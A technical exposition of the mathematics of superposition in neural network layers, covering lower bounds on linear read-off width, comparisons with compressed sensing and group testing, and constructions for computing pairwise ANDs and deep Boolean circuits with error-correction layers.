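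The proof first rescales each read-off vector so that rᵢ · vᵢ = 1. Since feature i must register when it is the only one active, its threshold is below 1. The earlier argument, with 1/k in place of ε/k, then gives k features whose entries in some row i have the same sign. If that sign is positive, activating these features while feature i is absent pushes feature i's read-off above 1, and so above its threshold.

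Garg and colleagues write out only this positive case, but the negative case needs only a small adjustment, which changes the constant and nothing else. The threshold is at least 0, because an empty input must not register. If the search uses entries above 1/(k − 1) instead, activating feature i together with k − 1 negative interferers brings its read-off below 0, so the decoder misses a feature that is present.

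Adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help either, because testing whether the output is positive is the same as comparing the linear read-off with a threshold. A ReLU can remove interference from the values it passes on, as it does for the triangle of features, but it doesn't lower the order of the width that a worst-case guarantee requires.

Vompa infers that standard sparse autoencoders face the same limit as linear decoders. This follows for autoencoders that give each feature one read-off vector, a bias and a ReLU. Another common type, TopK, keeps only the largest read-offs on each input, so its effective threshold changes with the input and the corollary does not directly apply. Decoders that search for a sparse explanation of the activations avoid the k² growth.

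### A version with explicit constants

These theorems don't specify Alon's constant, so they describe how width grows but don't give a width for any particular layer. Borobia and colleagues proved a lower bound on mean squared cross-talk, which leads to a weaker bound with explicit numbers, again for read-offs with unit response.

Suppose every read-off is within 1/2 of the correct value on every Boolean input with at most k active features. In each row of M, the k largest positive off-diagonal entries then add up to less than 1/2, so their squares add up to less than 1/4. The same holds for the k most negative entries. Every remaining entry is smaller than 1/(2k) in absolute value. The squared cross-talk in a row therefore totals less than 1/2 + m/(4k²), while the floor requires an average of at least m/d − 1 per row. Combining the two gives

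m/d < 3/2 + m/(4k²).

When m is much larger than k², the inequality requires a width of nearly 4k². A million features with k = 50 need at least about 9,850 neurons, whatever the code and read-off vectors. Random directions with a guarantee for every active set needed up to 222,000, so a wide gap remains between the two figures. At a width of 4,096, the inequality rules out a million features when k is 33 or more. At k = 64, it allows fewer than 8,192 features, twice the number of neurons. Under a worst-case guarantee, linear reading therefore loses almost all the benefit of superposition once k reaches the square root of the width.

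The same calculation fills a gap in the proof of Theorem 12, which Garg and colleagues state for all k below √m. Their proof can apply Alon's bound only when m exceeds k²(4k + 1). With a million features, this covers k up to 62, while the theorem is stated for k up to 999. For the values of k the proof misses, the theorem's logarithms nearly cancel, so the required width is only of order k². Adding up squares proves this directly, giving a width of at least about k²/3 for any choice of thresholds.

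### Which inputs the bound covers

If a layer is narrower than the lower bound, some k-sparse input causes a large error, but the network may never receive that input. Garg and colleagues define accessibility for an arbitrary set of inputs, but their theorems take that set to be all k-sparse vectors, and the proof fails if the set excludes the high-error input.

For example, suppose a million features are divided into 50 groups of 20,000, and at most one feature in each group can be active at a time, just as a short text is usually in only one language. If each group has its own 159 neurons, its 20,000 features can have directions whose overlaps all stay below 1/2. Each read-off then receives interference from at most one other feature, so 7,950 neurons are enough to read every permitted input correctly, with up to 50 features active. Any code that handles all inputs with 50 active features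 needs at least 9,850 neurons. For larger k, the width of the grouped code grows roughly in proportion to k rather than k².

The guarantee for this code covers more than 10²¹⁵ inputs without exception. The k² scaling therefore comes from allowing any feature's k worst interferers to be active together, which the grouping rules out, and not from the number of inputs. A random-input guarantee avoids this scaling by letting the decoder fail on such sets. For k = 50, Vompa's bound gives about 7,600 neurons at a 1% chance of failure.

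A restriction on the inputs helps only if it removes the harmful combinations. Suppose a network's inputs can combine any 20 features from a set of 10,000, while the remaining 990,000 features appear only in a few fixed patterns. The proof still applies to the 10,000 alone, and its explicit version requires 1,290 neurons, compared with 1,600 if all million features could combine freely. Tightly constraining 99% of the features therefore reduces the required number of neurons by only about 19%.

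Language allows unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July". Vompa argues that compositional reasoning may depend on reading such combinations without help from familiar co-occurrences. A network that must handle whatever a user writes is closer to the theorem's setting than one that only sees text like its training data.

The requirement may also be stricter than a network needs because all m features must be read off accurately. Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with d₂ neurons applies only d₂ linear read-offs, far fewer than m, and conclude that the layer probably does more than extract features one by one. If its neurons respond to combinations of features, the network can tolerate errors in individual read-offs that cancel in those combinations.

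## Sparse recovery and group testing

Reading each feature with one inner product takes roughly k² neurons if the guarantee must cover every active set, and about k log m if it must cover only most of them. The same choice arises in two older fields, compressed sensing and group testing. In compressed sensing, a stronger decoder shrinks the gap between the two guarantees to a constant factor, but no decoder can close it in group testing because the measurements destroy information.

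### ℓ1 minimization

A decoder with unlimited time needs very few neurons. In *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, Donoho and Tanner (2005) point out that 2k + 1 random measurements determine every k-sparse list of numbers. Finding that list is hard because the decoder may have to try every set of k features. For k = 27 and a million features, there are about 10¹³⁴ such sets.

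ℓ1 minimization replaces this search with a problem that standard software can solve. Write A for the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Among all lists of values z′ with Az′ = a, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This rule tends to pick sparse lists, though not always the right one.

In the code with three directions at 120 degrees, the decoder recovers one active feature but not two. The directions add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three values leaves the activation vector unchanged. If only feature 1 is active, the candidates are (1 + t, t, t), and the decoder correctly picks t = 0, which gives the smallest sum of absolute values. If features 1 and 2 are active, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t). For the true list, this sum is 2, but t = −1 gives (0, 0, −1) with sum 1, so the decoder reports only feature 3, with a negative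 value. A decoder restricted to nonnegative values cannot choose t = −1, and it recovers the pair.

The failure has a geometric explanation. For three features, the lists whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form an octahedron, which the code flattens into a hexagon with corners at ±v₁, ±v₂ and ±v₃. The corners v₁ and −v₂ are neighbours, so the edge between them stays on the boundary, and ℓ1 minimization recovers that signed pair. The edge from v₁ to v₂ falls inside the hexagon, so ℓ1 minimization fails on that pair. Only 6 of the octahedron's 12 edges stay on the boundary, so ℓ1 minimization recovers half of the signed pairs.

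Donoho and Tanner (2009) state in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* that, for any fixed code in general position, the share of signed active sets that ℓ1 minimization recovers equals the share of faces that survive. The code has a worst-case guarantee if every face survives, and a random-input guarantee for uniformly random active sets and signs if nearly every face survives.

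### Restricted isometry

The usual proof that one code can serve every active set relies on the restricted isometry property. A code has this property at level s, with constant θ, if

(1 − θ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + θ)‖z‖²

for every list z with at most s nonzero values, where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. At level 2k with θ below 1, two different k-sparse inputs cannot share an activation vector, because their difference has at most 2k nonzero values and A would have to shrink it to nothing.

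For ℓ1 minimization, it is enough that θ is below 1/2 at level 4k. Suppose the true list z has active set S, and the decoder returns z + h. Both lists give the same activations, so Ah = 0. The absolute values in z + h sum to no more than those in z, so the absolute values of h outside S sum to no more than those inside S.

Now sort the entries of h outside S by size, largest first, and cut them into blocks of 3k. No entry in a block exceeds the average size in the block before it, so the lengths of all blocks after the first add up to at most 1/√3 times the length of h on S. S and the first block together contain 4k features. The code keeps at least √(1 − θ) of the length of this part and stretches each later block by at most √(1 + θ). Since Ah = 0, the image of this part must cancel the combined image of the later blocks, which for nonzero h requires √(1 − θ) ≤ √((1 + θ)/3). That is false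 for θ < 1/2, so h is zero and the decoder's output is correct.

A random code of width d = O(k log(m/k)) has this property with high probability. For one fixed list, the chance that the code distorts its squared length by more than a fraction θ is exponentially small in d. A union bound extends this to all choices of 4k features and a fine grid of lists on each choice. The logarithm of the number of cases is of order k log(m/k), so a width of that order, with a large enough constant, keeps the total failure probability small. Garg and colleagues use this classical result as their point of comparison, in which one code of width linear in k allows exact recovery of every k-sparse input.

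The union bound for inner products runs over essentially the same active sets, but it leads to k² because each failure is more likely. A single read-off has to resolve a value of 1 despite interference from k features, and it fails with probability about exp(−d/(8k)). The isometry property allows an error proportional to the squared length of the whole list, which is k for k Boolean features, so the exponent in its failure probability is proportional to d instead of d/k.

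*Compressed Sensing* (Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner, 2009) lists restricted isometry, convex polytopes and geometric functional analysis as ways to prove such theorems. Counting polytope faces gives sharper constants than restricted isometry does.

### Every active set or most of them

Donoho and Tanner study codes with independent, normally distributed entries and find two sharp thresholds for k. A random code almost certainly lets ℓ1 minimization recover every active set if k is below the strong threshold, and all but a vanishing fraction of them if k is below the weak threshold.

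| Code | Feature values | Every active set | Most active sets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2d, both large | either sign | k up to 0.089d | k up to 0.385d | 4.3 |
| m = 2d, both large | never negative | 0.134d | 0.558d | 4.2 |
| m = 100,000, d = 10,000 | either sign | 484 | 1,543 | 3.2 |
| m = 1,000,000, d = 4,096 | either sign | 107 | 373 | 3.5 |

The third row comes from *Exponential Bounds Implying Construction of Compressed Sensing Matrices* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008), which proves guarantees for specific sizes. In that row, a random draw has at least an even chance of handling every set of 484 active features, and the expected failure rate for sets of 1,543 is one in 10¹⁵. The last row evaluates the large-size threshold formulas at the width used throughout. The 2008 bounds for specific sizes are somewhat lower, at about 100 and 260 active features for a 1% failure rate.

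Donoho and Tanner prove that as d/m shrinks, the width needed approaches 2k ln(m/d) for most active sets and 2e · k ln(m/(d√π)) for all of them, so the ratio falls towards e, or about 2.7. When d is almost as large as m, Donoho (2006), in *High-Dimensional Centrally Symmetric Polytopes with Neighborliness Proportional to Dimension*, finds that the limit on k is d for most sets and at least about 0.168d for every set. The stronger guarantee is therefore more demanding by a factor of roughly three to six, at any size.

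This factor stays constant because failures disappear quickly as k falls. The weak threshold requires the expected number of lost faces to be a small fraction of all faces, and the strong threshold requires it to be below one. The number of faces is exponential in about k log(m/k), which is of order d just below the weak threshold. Lowering k by a constant factor makes the lost fraction exponentially small at a comparable rate, which is enough to bring the expected number of lost faces below one.

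The guarantee for every active set is also stronger than the one for linear reading because it allows the active values to be arbitrarily large. Donoho and Tanner describe an application to transmission errors in which the decoder removes all the errors even though a malicious opponent knows the code and chooses their positions and sizes.

In the example with a million features and 4,096 neurons, ℓ1 minimization handles every active set of up to about 100 features, while inner products with random directions handle only 5 to 7. A better code could raise the limit for ℓ1 minimization by at most a constant factor. Linial and Novik (2006) prove this in *How neighborly can a centrally symmetric polytope be?*, where they show that the best possible k is of order d/(1 + log(m/d)).

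The weak threshold seems not to depend much on the kind of code. Donoho and Tanner solved 2,948,000 problems with eight non-Gaussian kinds of matrix, including random 0/1 entries and randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix. The success rate crossed 50% almost exactly where the Gaussian theory predicts, and the small discrepancies shrank as the problems grew. But they placed the nonzero values at random positions. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) likewise measures success as a fraction of all possible active sets. Neither approach locates the strong threshold for these codes, and experiments with random positions are unlikely to find it, because a random sample will almost never include the rare sets that fail.

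### Why coherence stops near √d

A standard theorem uses coherence to guarantee that ℓ1 minimization recovers every active set with k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This condition is equivalent to the coherence test for inner products, so in the example it again covers four active features for the random code and at most 32 for any other. When m is at least 2d, μ cannot fall much below 1/√d, so coherence can guarantee recovery only up to about k = √d, even though the true limit is far higher.

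A cleverer proof from coherence alone would not help much, because some codes with very low coherence do fail there. Take four neurons and eight features. Four feature directions are the coordinate axes, and the other four are the vectors (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. The coherence is 1/2, and yet

(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 + (1, 1, −1, −1)/2.

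Two different pairs of features produce the same activation vector, so no decoder can tell them apart. With 4,096 neurons, the same construction gives 8,192 features with a coherence of 1/64, and a set of 64 coordinate features produces the same activation vector as a set of 64 others. Any theorem that guarantees recovery of well over √d active features must therefore use more than coherence or exclude some active sets.

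Joel Tropp's 2008 work on random subdictionaries does both. A subdictionary is the set of k feature directions belonging to one active set. If these directions are far from linearly dependent, least squares can recover the features' values once the active set is known. The deviation from 1 of the eigenvalues of the directions' k × k matrix of inner products measures how close they are to dependence. The coherence μ bounds this deviation by (k − 1)μ, but the bound no longer rules out linear dependence once k exceeds about 1/μ.

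For a random active set, Tropp bounds the eigenvalues by two smaller terms. The first is the set's average share of the whole code's overlap, about k/m times the square of the code's spectral norm. For unit-length directions that square is at least m/d, so the first term is about k/d for codes close to this minimum. The second term measures how much the chosen set departs from this average, and it stays small if the coherence is at most of order 1/log m. When a code meets both conditions, almost all active sets are well conditioned for k up to order d/log m. The code that mixes coordinate axes with ±1 patterns meets both, so its collisions at k = 64 must be very rare among random sets.

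Good conditioning doesn't reveal which features are active, however, and Tropp's theorem for ℓ1 minimization also needs the random signs that Boolean features lack.

### Group testing

Group testing began in the 1940s as a plan to use fewer blood tests by pooling samples. There are d tests for m items, at most k of which are positive. Each test examines a pool of items and comes out positive if at least one of them is positive. In a network layer, an item corresponds to a Boolean feature, and a test corresponds to a neuron that outputs 1 when one or more of its features are active.

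The simplest decoder marks every item that appears in a negative test as negative and the rest as positive. It makes a mistake when a negative item appears only in tests that also contain a positive item. A test design is k-disjunct if, for any k items and any other item, at least one test contains that other item and none of the k. With such a design, the decoder correctly identifies any set of at most k positives.

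A small design has 25 tests, arranged in a 5 × 5 grid, and 125 items. Each item is a polynomial f(x) = ax² + bx + c with coefficients from 0 to 4 and arithmetic modulo 5, and is included in the five tests at positions (x, f(x)). Two different polynomials agree for at most two values of x, so two items share at most two tests. The design is therefore 2-disjunct, since two positives can cover at most four of another item's five tests, leaving at least one negative test to rule that item out if it is not positive.

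The decoder can fail when three items are positive. Suppose these are x² − x, x² + 1 and x + 1. The negative item f(x) = 0 is in the tests (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). The item x² − x is in the first two of these tests, x² + 1 is in the next two, because 5 and 10 are multiples of 5, and x + 1 is in the last. All five tests are therefore positive, and the decoder wrongly reports f(x) = 0 as positive. Only 3,840 of the 310,124 triples of other items cause this error.

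A test that counted the positives in its pool would give 1 at (0, 0) without the hidden item and 2 with it. A yes-or-no test gives the same result in both cases, so no decoder can determine whether f(x) = 0 is positive. In general, if k − 1 positives hide an item, adding that item to the positives changes no test result. Identifying every set of at most k positives therefore requires a (k − 1)-disjunct design, even with unlimited computing time.

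Random pools work well when the positives are chosen without knowledge of the design. Suppose each item is placed in each test independently with probability 1/(k + 1). A test clears a given negative item if it contains that item and none of the k positives, which happens with probability at least 1/(e(k + 1)). The probability that none of the d tests clears the item is therefore at most exp(−d/(e(k + 1))), and a union bound over the m items shows that order k log m tests are enough. With 4,096 tests and a million items, this allows 81 positives at a failure rate of 1%. Guaranteeing that a single design works for every set of positives requires a union bound over those sets too. This lowers the limit to 10 positives with the same numbers of tests and items, and the number of tests needed then grows as k² log m.

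Arkadii D'yachkov and Vyacheslav Rykov proved in 1982 that this growth is nearly unavoidable, with a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log m on the number of tests in any k-disjunct design. Zoltán Füredi later found a short proof. In its simplest form, a test is private if only one item takes part in it, so with d tests, at most d items can have a private one. An item without a private test shares each of its tests with some other item, so it needs at least k + 1 tests, or k other items could cover them all. If j ≤ k other items already cover some of its tests, it still needs at least k − j + 1 uncovered tests, or k − j more items could cover the rest.

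If k + 1 items have no private test, the first has at least k + 1 tests, the second adds at least k new ones, and so on down to 1, so together they use at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 tests. With k = 90 that is 4,186, more than the 4,096 available. So at most 90 items lack a private test, and the design holds fewer than 4,200 items, hardly more than one per test. Füredi's full proof replaces single tests with groups of about 2d/k² tests, which yields the logarithms.

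### Does linear reading share the argument?

The lower bound for disjunct designs has the same form as the one that Garg and colleagues prove for linear decoders, and both are a factor of log k below the best constructions. The proofs share little beyond the general idea of finding k features that together overwhelm one. The proof for linear decoders uses the fact that a matrix close to the identity cannot have low rank. Rank has no role in group testing, where results are not additive, and private tests have no counterpart among real-valued directions, whose overlaps can cancel.

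The constructions do share an argument. If any two items have less than 1/k of their tests in common, k items cannot cover all the tests of another, just as k features with coherence below 1/k cannot add up to a full unit of interference. The same matrix can serve both purposes. William Kautz and Richard Singleton described larger versions of the polynomial design in 1964. A number system of 64 elements and polynomials of degree at most 3 give 4,096 tests and about 16.8 million items. Each item takes part in 64 tests and shares at most three with any other, so the design is 21-disjunct.

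The same columns can also serve as feature directions in an ordinary layer that adds, where a linear decoder can handle every active set of up to 21 features. When k features are active, the average over one feature's 64 neurons is at least 1 if that feature is present and at most 3k/64 if it is absent. For k = 21, the second bound is 63/64, so a threshold can still separate the two cases, but the gap is only 1/64. The limit of 21 is still at least three times that of random directions. Because all overlaps here are positive, interference never lowers the average of a feature that is present, and the threshold can be much higher than 1/2.

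But the quadratic growth has a different cause in each field. A linear decoder fails to use information in the activations that ℓ1 minimization can extract. In group testing, the yes-or-no results no longer contain that information.

### What a single layer can use

A network layer adds its feature directions, as in compressed sensing, but the next layer can read them with only one linear map and one simple nonlinearity per neuron. When a single neuron must detect a feature, the k² bound of Garg and colleagues applies to this kind of decoder, so the decoder cannot achieve the linear rate of ℓ1 minimization. They leave more powerful decoders, such as two-layer networks, as an open question.

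Several layers could in principle imitate a solver for ℓ1 minimization. A common method starts with a guess for all the feature values. In each round, it compares the activations the guess would produce with the real ones, corrects the guess and sets small values to zero. A round looks much like a network layer. But the standard method stores a separate number for every feature between rounds, so a million features would need a million neurons, whereas superposition represents features with fewer neurons than features.

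When the active set is random, the network loses less by using inner products instead of ℓ1 minimization. Inner products already achieve a width of order k log m, and ℓ1 minimization improves only the constant. In the example, ℓ1 minimization raises the provable number of active features from 27 to about 260 at a 1% failure rate, compared with an increase from 5 to about 100 when the guarantee must hold for every active set.

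A researcher studying a network from outside can run any decoder on its activations. If the feature directions are known and the activations contain little else, ℓ1 minimization may recover a hundred active features from a layer in which linear probes would fail on some of the same inputs. This recovery would show that the layer stores those features, but the next layer might still be unable to read them.

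## Computing pairwise ANDs and deep circuits: Hänni and co-authors

The next layer of a network usually has to combine the previous layer's features into new ones, not just read them. Hänni and colleagues ask how many neurons this takes. Their basic task is to compute the AND of every pair of m Boolean features when at most k are active. One neuron per pair would be enough, because ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise, but a million features would then require about 500 billion neurons.

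A much smaller layer can succeed if it only has to make each AND readable within a tolerance ε, using a linear read-off with a constant term. The task is only interesting when ε is below 1/4, because a linear read-off of the inputs can achieve 1/4 without any hidden neurons. The expression (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 − 1/4 equals −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when none, one or both of the features are active, so it is always within 1/4 of the AND.

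### Sharing neurons between pairs

The first construction assumes basis-aligned inputs, meaning each feature has its own coordinate. Every neuron has a bias of −1 and gives each feature a weight of 1 with probability p = log²m/√d and a weight of 0 otherwise. Its output is the number of active features connected to it minus one, or zero if that is negative. To read the AND of features i and j, the decoder averages the neurons connected to both, of which there are about p²d = log⁴m.

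The interference depends on how many of the two features are active:

- If both are active, each shared neuron outputs 1 plus the number of other active features connected to it. The average is about 1 + (k − 2)p.
- If one is active, it cancels the bias, and the neuron outputs the number of other active features connected to it. The average is about (k − 1)p instead of 0.
- If neither is active, the neuron stays silent unless at least two other active features are connected to it. The average is about k²p²/2.

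All of these errors are positive, so none cancel. The read-off is accurate because an unrelated feature rarely reaches a shared neuron.

Hänni and colleagues bound the error by a constant times k² log²m/√d when at least one of the two features is active, and by a constant times k³ log⁴m/d when neither is. For fixed k, they simplify both bounds to order log⁴m/√d, so a width of order log⁸m/ε² is enough to keep the error within ε. The number of neurons grows only as a power of log m, even though the number of ANDs grows as m².

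The formula is less favorable at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is already about 25 billion for a million features. At ε = 0.1, the formula therefore gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron per pair.

The construction is better than this formula implies. With a million features, k = 3 and ε = 0.1, it can use p = 0.02 and 4.6 million neurons, so each pair of features shares about 1,840 neurons.

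| Active features | Output of a neuron shared by i and j | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| i, j and one other | 1, or 2 if the other is connected | 1.02 | 1 |
| i and two others | how many of the two others are connected | 0.04 | 0 |
| three others | one less than the number connected, if at least two are | 0.001 | 0 |

The middle row is the hardest case. For one pair and two particular other features, a Chernoff bound (the same type of tail bound as for random directions) puts the probability that the average reaches 0.1 below 4 × 10⁻²⁶. There are about 2.5 × 10²³ such combinations, so by the union bound, a random draw has about a 99% chance of giving correct readouts for all 500 billion ANDs on every input with at most three active features.

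For a single active set fixed in advance, 1.5 million neurons give the same confidence. The gap widens as k grows. The connection probability must shrink as 1/k to keep the average error fixed, so a pair shares only about d/k² neurons, up to a constant. Each pair must share on the order of log m neurons to cover one active set, and on the order of k log m to cover every active set. The width therefore grows as k² log m for one active set and as k³ log m for all of them. For k = 20, this means about 150 million and 1.8 billion neurons, respectively.

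### From one input to every input

Only the weights are random in this construction. The proofs show that, for a fixed input, the network is accurate "outside negligible probability" over the draw of the weights. The term comes from cryptography, where a probability is negligible if it falls faster than every power of 1/m as m grows. For example, exp(−log²m) is negligible, but 1/m¹⁰⁰ is not.

This definition accounts for some of the logarithms in the construction. A sum of many random terms strays from its mean by √(log m) standard deviations with a probability that is a power of 1/m, which is too large to count as negligible. The proofs therefore allow for deviations of up to log m standard deviations, beyond which the probability is negligible, and this adds logarithmic factors to the width.

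When k is constant, there are at most about mᵏ inputs. Multiplying a negligible failure probability by mᵏ leaves it negligible, so by the union bound a random network is accurate on all of them with probability close to 1 when m is large. At least one network must therefore be accurate on every input, which is a worst-case guarantee even though the proof considers one input at a time.

A remark in the appendix extends the argument to k growing as a power of log m. The number of inputs is then exponential in a power of log m, and Hänni and colleagues say that small changes to the parameters make the failure probability shrink faster than the number of inputs grows. They call this straightforward to check but do not check it for each theorem.

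### Inputs already in superposition

In a real network, the features reaching a layer may already share coordinates. Hänni and colleagues handle this by composing two linear maps. The first approximately reads each feature using that feature's direction, and the second applies the random connections. The product of the two maps is a single weight matrix, so the network still has one layer. Their theorem gives a width of order √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and the same network again works for every input when k is constant.

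The abstract gives m^(2/3) for the same task, and a direct estimate supports that figure for this network. Each neuron now sums the values of its pm connected features and their read-off errors, each about √(k/d) in size. If the errors have random signs, they total about √(pmk/d). Since p is close to 1/√d, this total is small only if d is well above (km)^(2/3). Averaging over the shared neurons does not remove this noise, because the ReLU keeps its positive half.

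The claim that √m neurons are enough can still hold, because another network in the same paper, with dense random weights, needs fewer neurons.

### Random networks already contain the ANDs

Suppose every weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution and every bias is zero. To read the AND of features i and j, the decoder adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for i and j have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of the others, and rescales the result.

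With unit-variance weights and only feature i active, a neuron outputs 0.40 on average. The weight for j has no effect on this output, so the difference between the same-sign and opposite-sign averages is zero. When both features are active, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the opposite-sign ones. The averages become 0.80 and 0.33, and the nonzero difference indicates that both features are active. Other active features add noise and shrink the difference roughly as 1/√k, but it is still detectable when averaged over enough neurons.

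For basis-aligned inputs, a width of order 1/ε² is again enough, up to logarithms. For inputs in superposition, Hänni and colleagues state that d neurons can handle m = dᶜ features for any constant c, with an error of order 1/√d up to logarithms. This result requires exactly k active features, because the proof needs all activation vectors to have nearly the same length. Allowing fewer takes two more layers to even out the lengths.

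The result means that a linear probe can find the AND of two features in a layer that was never trained to compute it. A probe can also find their XOR (exactly one of the two is active), because it equals xᵢ + xⱼ minus twice the AND. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why researchers could read XORs of arbitrary features from language models. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that later layers use what it detects.

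### Correcting errors between layers

A Boolean circuit applies many such operations in sequence. Hänni and colleagues consider circuits with m gates per layer, where each gate takes at most two inputs.

One network layer can compute a shallow circuit. Changing the bias from −1 to 1 − n makes the shared neurons detect ANDs of n features, and any Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs. But a circuit with L layers can require ANDs of up to 2^L features, so the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

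A deep network can instead use one layer to compute each layer of the circuit. It computes only the m gates that the circuit needs, because computing all pairwise ANDs would leave it with m²/2 features after one step. Small errors in one layer feed into the next and may grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer.

A correction layer writes the features in a new random code. Each feature connects to each neuron with probability 1/√(dk), with a weight of +1 or −1, and so reaches about √(d/k) neurons. If all incoming read-offs were exact, each neuron would receive a whole number, usually −1, 0 or 1. The layer then applies a staircase function that rounds any value within 1/3 of a whole number between −2 and 2 to that number. This removes incoming noise below 1/3. The remaining errors come from collisions in the new code.

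For example, suppose a million features, four of them active, are stored in 500,000 numbers. Each feature connects to about 354 numbers, and each number to about 707 features. An absent feature typically shares about one of its numbers with the active ones, which makes its read-off wrong by 1/354, or about 0.003. In the next correction layer, 707 errors of this size with random signs add up to about 0.075. The sum exceeds 1/3 in only about five of the 500,000 numbers, and each of those mistakes changes a read-off by only about 0.003. However, the staircase takes eight ReLU neurons for each number, or four million in all, a constant factor that the theorem's notation omits.

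The network must be wide enough that a correction layer can tolerate the errors from a computing layer. A correction layer tolerates incoming errors up to about d^(1/4)/(m^(1/2)k^(1/4)), while a computing layer produces errors of about k/√d, ignoring logarithms. These errors are small enough if d is at least about m^(2/3)k^(5/3). The theorem states a width of order m^(2/3)k², up to logarithms, for a circuit whose depth is at most a power of m. The network has twice as many layers as the circuit.

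The factor k² limits the saving. A network with one neuron per gate needs only m neurons per layer and makes no errors. Even ignoring the hidden logarithms and constants, m^(2/3)k² is less than m only if k is less than m^(1/6), which is 10 for a million features.

The sequence of layers also depends on how a readable feature is defined. Hänni and colleagues prove that if two features are only linearly separable, meaning that some threshold distinguishes present from absent but with no minimum gap between them, there may be no layer after which their AND is linearly separable. Defining readability by a small uniform error instead leaves a gap between the present and absent values that the staircase can use.

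### What "outside negligible probability" ranges over

The theorem for deep circuits guarantees accuracy on "all but a negligible fraction" of the inputs that keep every layer of the circuit k-sparse. The correction-layer proof in Appendix D.4 involves no randomly drawn inputs, even though that wording sounds like a statement about random inputs.

| Step in Appendix D.4 | Fixed in advance | Random |
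|---|---|---|
| Each neuron has about the expected number of connections | Nothing | Connections |
| Incoming errors shift every neuron by less than 1/3 | The input and its incoming errors | Connections and signs |
| Collisions change each new read-off only slightly | The active set | Connections and signs |
| The corrected layer represents the input accurately | The input | The new code |

According to Appendix E, only the network's parameters are random, and a network with random parameters is safe even on an adversarially chosen input. The safety claim holds only if the adversary chooses the input without seeing the weights, as in the guarantee for a fixed list of inputs.

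This guarantee holds for each permitted input, so averaging over those inputs, as before, gives the theorem's claim that some network fails on only a negligible fraction of them.

For constant k, the proof supports a stronger claim than this wording. The union bound over mᵏ inputs also applies to the deep network, because its depth is at most a power of m and each layer's weights are drawn afresh. If the steps are correct, one deep network works on every permitted input. The remark about failure probabilities that shrink faster would extend this to k growing as a power of log m.

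The appendix also lets k grow as a power of m. The number of active sets then grows much faster than the stated failure probabilities shrink, so the union bound no longer gives a guarantee for every input. One part of the random-input result actually fails for chosen inputs. A correction layer normally leaves an error of about √(k/d), because an absent feature collides with the active ones in about one place. But about m/k features collide with any given feature somewhere, and an adversary can activate k of them with the harmful sign, which raises the error to at least about k√(k/d).

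This larger error is still small at the theorem's width when k is below m^(1/6), so it does not refute a uniform guarantee. A rough calculation suggests that a chain of correction layers would work on every input at a larger width, about m^(2/3)k^(7/3) up to logarithms. In this calculation, the stated limit on incoming errors leaves enough room for a union bound over all active sets, and the worst error from collisions stays close to k√(k/d). The computing layers would need the same analysis. The k² lower bound of Garg and colleagues for linear read-offs doesn't rule out a uniform guarantee either. For k growing as a power of m, the uniform claim is unproved at the theorem's width, but no counterexample is known.

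The published proof of the random-input version is only a sketch. The main text covers the deep theorem in a few sentences. To handle features that enter many gates, the appendix splits the circuit's wiring into balanced pieces. It mentions an inductive argument that this is possible but doesn't include the argument. The appendix also still contains working notes such as "EXPAND" and "WTS" (want to show). Shi and colleagues describe the evidence for the theorem as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

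### How much a negligible fraction can hold

A million features have about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible active sets of size 20. Suppose a network fails on a fraction exp(−ln²m) of them, which is negligible by the definition above. For a million features, that fraction is 1.3 × 10⁻⁸³, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ active sets. If each of the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a large training text produces one active set, the network fails on about 500,000 times as many sets as the text produces. The failures could therefore include every active set produced by all the text ever written.

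The excluded part must be empty only if the fraction is below one in 4 × 10¹⁰¹, or about 1/m¹⁷. A negligible function falls below this value once m is large enough, but the definition puts no limit on how large m must be. For example, a failure rate that equals 1 for every m up to a billion and 0 for every larger m is negligible.

Such an outcome is very unlikely if the weights are random and independent of the text. At the same failure rate, the chance of an error on any of ten trillion active sets chosen beforehand is about 10⁻⁷⁰. But the theorem as stated guarantees only that a network with a small excluded fraction exists, and training could produce a network that fails on common inputs.

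Requiring the circuit to stay k-sparse also skews which inputs the fraction covers. The theorem leaves some inputs with few active features out of the fraction entirely, because they switch on many gates in a later layer. Even a uniform draw from the remaining inputs need not be uniform over active sets of size k.

### Active sets in later layers

A uniformly random active set at the first layer generally does not produce a uniformly random one at the next. With 20 active features, 190 of the 500 billion pairwise ANDs are active. There are about 10¹⁸⁷¹ ways to choose 190 ANDs, but at most 4 × 10¹⁰¹ of these choices can occur. For example, if the AND of features 1 and 2 and the AND of features 1 and 3 are both active, the AND of features 2 and 3 must be active too.

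Circuits that compute only selected gates have the same problem. Suppose a circuit uses the AND of features 1 and 2 in twenty places and computes it with a separate gate each time. If the input is a random set of 20 features, all twenty gates are active with probability 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the active gates were instead a uniformly random set of twenty, that probability would be 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰².

ANDs that share a feature are the most likely to be active together, and they also interfere most. In the one-layer network, the read-off for the AND of features 1 and 2 averages the neurons connected to both. With p = 0.02, 2% of these neurons also connect to feature 3, so they are also used to read off the AND of features 1 and 3. Only 0.04% are used for the AND of features 3 and 4. All these overlaps are positive, so they don't cancel. A random-input bound that assumes independent features or signs therefore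 cannot be applied separately to each layer.

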